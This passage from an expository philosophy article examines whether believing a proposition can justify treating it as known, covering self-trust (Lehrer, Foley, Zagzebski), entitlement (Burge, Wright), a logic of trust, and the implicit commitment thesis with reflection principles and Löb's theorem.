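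The house program's log is a diary in this sense. If "the door is locked" is still in the knowledge base, it has the same support as before, and the rule adds none. If the program has lost the sentence and finds only the log entry, the entry serves as testimony from its earlier self. If 95% of such entries have proved correct, the program can assign a probability of about 95% to the door having been locked at the time of the entry, and a lower probability to its being locked now. The log gives the program a reason to believe the sentence, but not one strong enough to treat it as settled.

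Some philosophers hold that only present evidence can justify a present belief. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* contrasts this view with one on which the justification for my belief that Saint Louis has great barbecue depends directly on my having once heard it from an apparent connoisseur. If only present evidence counts, a detective who has forgotten his clues needs a new reason for thinking it was Plum, and the fact that he believes it is an obvious candidate. In that case, "I believe p" plays a larger role in justification than Barnett allows, though its strength as evidence still depends on the detective's track record.

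### Self-trust and entitlement

Several philosophers conclude that people have to trust themselves to some extent without independent proof. Keith Lehrer's argument comes closest to the belief-to-knowledge rule. He reasons that he accepts p and is trustworthy in what he accepts, so it is reasonable for him to accept p. He also accepts that he is trustworthy, so the argument applies to its own premise. Lehrer saw this as a strength, but an untrustworthy person could give the same argument.

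Richard Foley holds that it can be rational to rely on one's own faculties and opinions even though any argument for their reliability is circular, since it must rely on them. This trust has limits, and one can lose it when one's opinions conflict. Linda Zagzebski argues that people naturally trust their faculties before they reflect, and that someone who discovers the circularity can rationally continue to trust them. She holds that the beliefs that deserve trust are those that survive conscientious reflection, in which one uses one's faculties as carefully as one can to reach the truth.

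Burge and Crispin Wright speak of entitlement, a right to rely on something without having evidence for it. Burge's Acceptance Principle lets a person accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Barnett reads Burge as also holding that memory and testimony pass on whatever justification the original belief had. On that reading, if the detective's diary records one conclusion he reasoned out well and another he jumped to, only the first would be justified when he reads them. Barnett thinks both have the same standing for him now, since he can't tell which one he reasoned out well.

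Wright's entitlements cover background assumptions that an inquiry can't do without, such as "my senses are working". An agent may trust such an assumption if there is no sufficient reason to doubt it and any attempt to support it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure.

| Philosopher | What one may do | Does this license the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Lehrer | Conclude that it is reasonable to accept p | No, because the conclusion is about accepting p, and p may be false |
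| Foley | Rely on one's opinions unless they conflict | Only for a revisable belief |
| Zagzebski | Trust beliefs that survive careful reflection | Only after the reflection, by which time one already has the belief |
| Burge | Accept a remembered or reported claim unless there is reason to doubt it | For a revisable belief, justified no better than the original |
| Wright | Trust the assumptions that an inquiry needs | No, because "the door is locked" is not such an assumption |

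None of these views lets an agent treat p as settled merely because it believes p. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) presents a formal logic of trust that is similarly limited. It uses Tφ to mean "φ is trusted" and proves φ → Tφ, but not Tφ → φ. Assuming that nobody trusts a contradiction, Tφ implies "not not φ", because if φ led to a contradiction, trusting φ would lead to trusting a contradiction. In classical logic "not not φ" is equivalent to φ, so trust would coincide with truth. But the paper uses intuitionistic logic, in which showing that φ can't be refuted does not prove φ. Without the assumption, Tφ does not even imply "not not φ", since one can trust a false sentence.

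### What accepting a theory commits one to

Trust in one's own reasoning may seem easier to defend in mathematics. Someone who accepts the axioms and rules of PA believes that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. It would be odd for her to add "PA proves p, but p may be false", which sounds much like Moore's absurd sentence. According to the implicit commitment thesis, which grew out of Solomon Feferman's work on reflection principles, accepting a theory commits one to its soundness, which the theory itself can't prove.

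The thesis does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the new commitment concerns proofs in the old theory. It also differs from the belief-to-knowledge rule, because the mathematician's trust in PA's theorems rests on her reasons for accepting its axioms, and the mere fact that she accepts them adds no support. Yudkowsky drew the same lesson from Löb's theorem in a 2008 blog post. *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* summarises his advice to trust a thought because trustworthy rules generated it, and never just because one thinks it.

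Walter Dean objected in 2014 that a person's reasons for accepting a theory may not extend to its soundness. A finitist accepts only reasoning about finite objects and step-by-step calculations. On one well-known analysis, this reasoning amounts to primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. The finitist accepts each of its theorems, but the statement that all of them are true goes beyond the theory, so she has no finitist reason to accept it. If the thesis held for everyone, her position would be incoherent, but it doesn't seem to be.

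Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza responded in 2019 that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core, which includes the claim that its axioms are true, but that whether she is also committed to reflection principles depends on why she accepts the theory. Leon Horsten argued in 2021 that reflecting on a theory one accepts can give a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. This kind of warrant is close to Wright's entitlement. Cezary Cieśliński uses a predicate for "believable" instead of "true". He shows that the soundness of an accepted theory is believable, much as Weaver showed that consistency is assertible.

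*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives the stronger commitment from two principles. Invariance means, roughly, that two lists of axioms carry the same commitments if a weak arithmetic can prove that they have the same theorems. The other principle, which the paper calls reflection, is that if one's axioms provably include φ(0), φ(1) and so on, one is committed to "every number satisfies φ". Either principle alone need not take anyone beyond the original theory, but together they do:

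1. Let T be the accepted theory. For any numbers m and n, T proves "if m codes a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". T can establish each of these by a finite check, as it can for proofs of limited length.
2. Add all these sentences to T's axioms. The longer list has the same theorems, so by invariance it carries the same commitments.
3. By the second principle, one is committed to the general statement "for all m and n, if m codes a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".
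4. This is uniform reflection for T.

Dean's finitist can reject step 3. She accepts each sentence on the list but has no reason to accept the generalisation, just as the boiler program could prove that each particular minute is safe without proving the general statement that all of them are. The argument therefore identifies the step she has to reject but gives her little reason to accept it.

If accepting a theory always commits one to its soundness, then accepting a consistent theory can commit one to a contradiction. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) discusses a requirement, from earlier work by Martin Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai, that a theory of truth be consistent with its own reflection principles. The truth theory FS fails this requirement because it is ω-inconsistent. FS proves each of the sentences TⁿM in McGee's argument, and uniform reflection then yields "TⁿM holds for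 every n", which FS refutes. Someone who accepts FS must therefore either deny that this commits her to its soundness or give the theory up. Giving it up seems better if she took FS to be true, but she could keep it as a tool for proving theorems about numbers.

### Working without a final justification

A person can keep using a method of reasoning without having settled any of this. *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*, a personal essay, makes this point about empirical, mathematical and ethical reasoning, each of which has basic principles that it can't justify from within. For example, people expect methods that worked in the past to keep working, but they can't justify that expectation by its past success without assuming it. This doesn't hinder someone calculating the strength of a beam. According to the essay, readers should stop supposing that the reason for trusting a system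 lies inside that system, but they needn't become sceptics.

The author suspects that unresolved doubts of this kind weaken people's confidence in their work, and recommends setting aside time to face them, as the author did during a year in a monastery. The only evidence is the author's own experience. Several commenters were content to carry on without an ultimate justification.

An agent can carry on in this way without the belief-to-knowledge rule. The engineer relies on arithmetic that she can't justify from the ground up. If she comes to doubt her figure for the beam, she can repeat the calculation by another method or load the beam to see whether it holds, but recalling her belief in the figure won't help.
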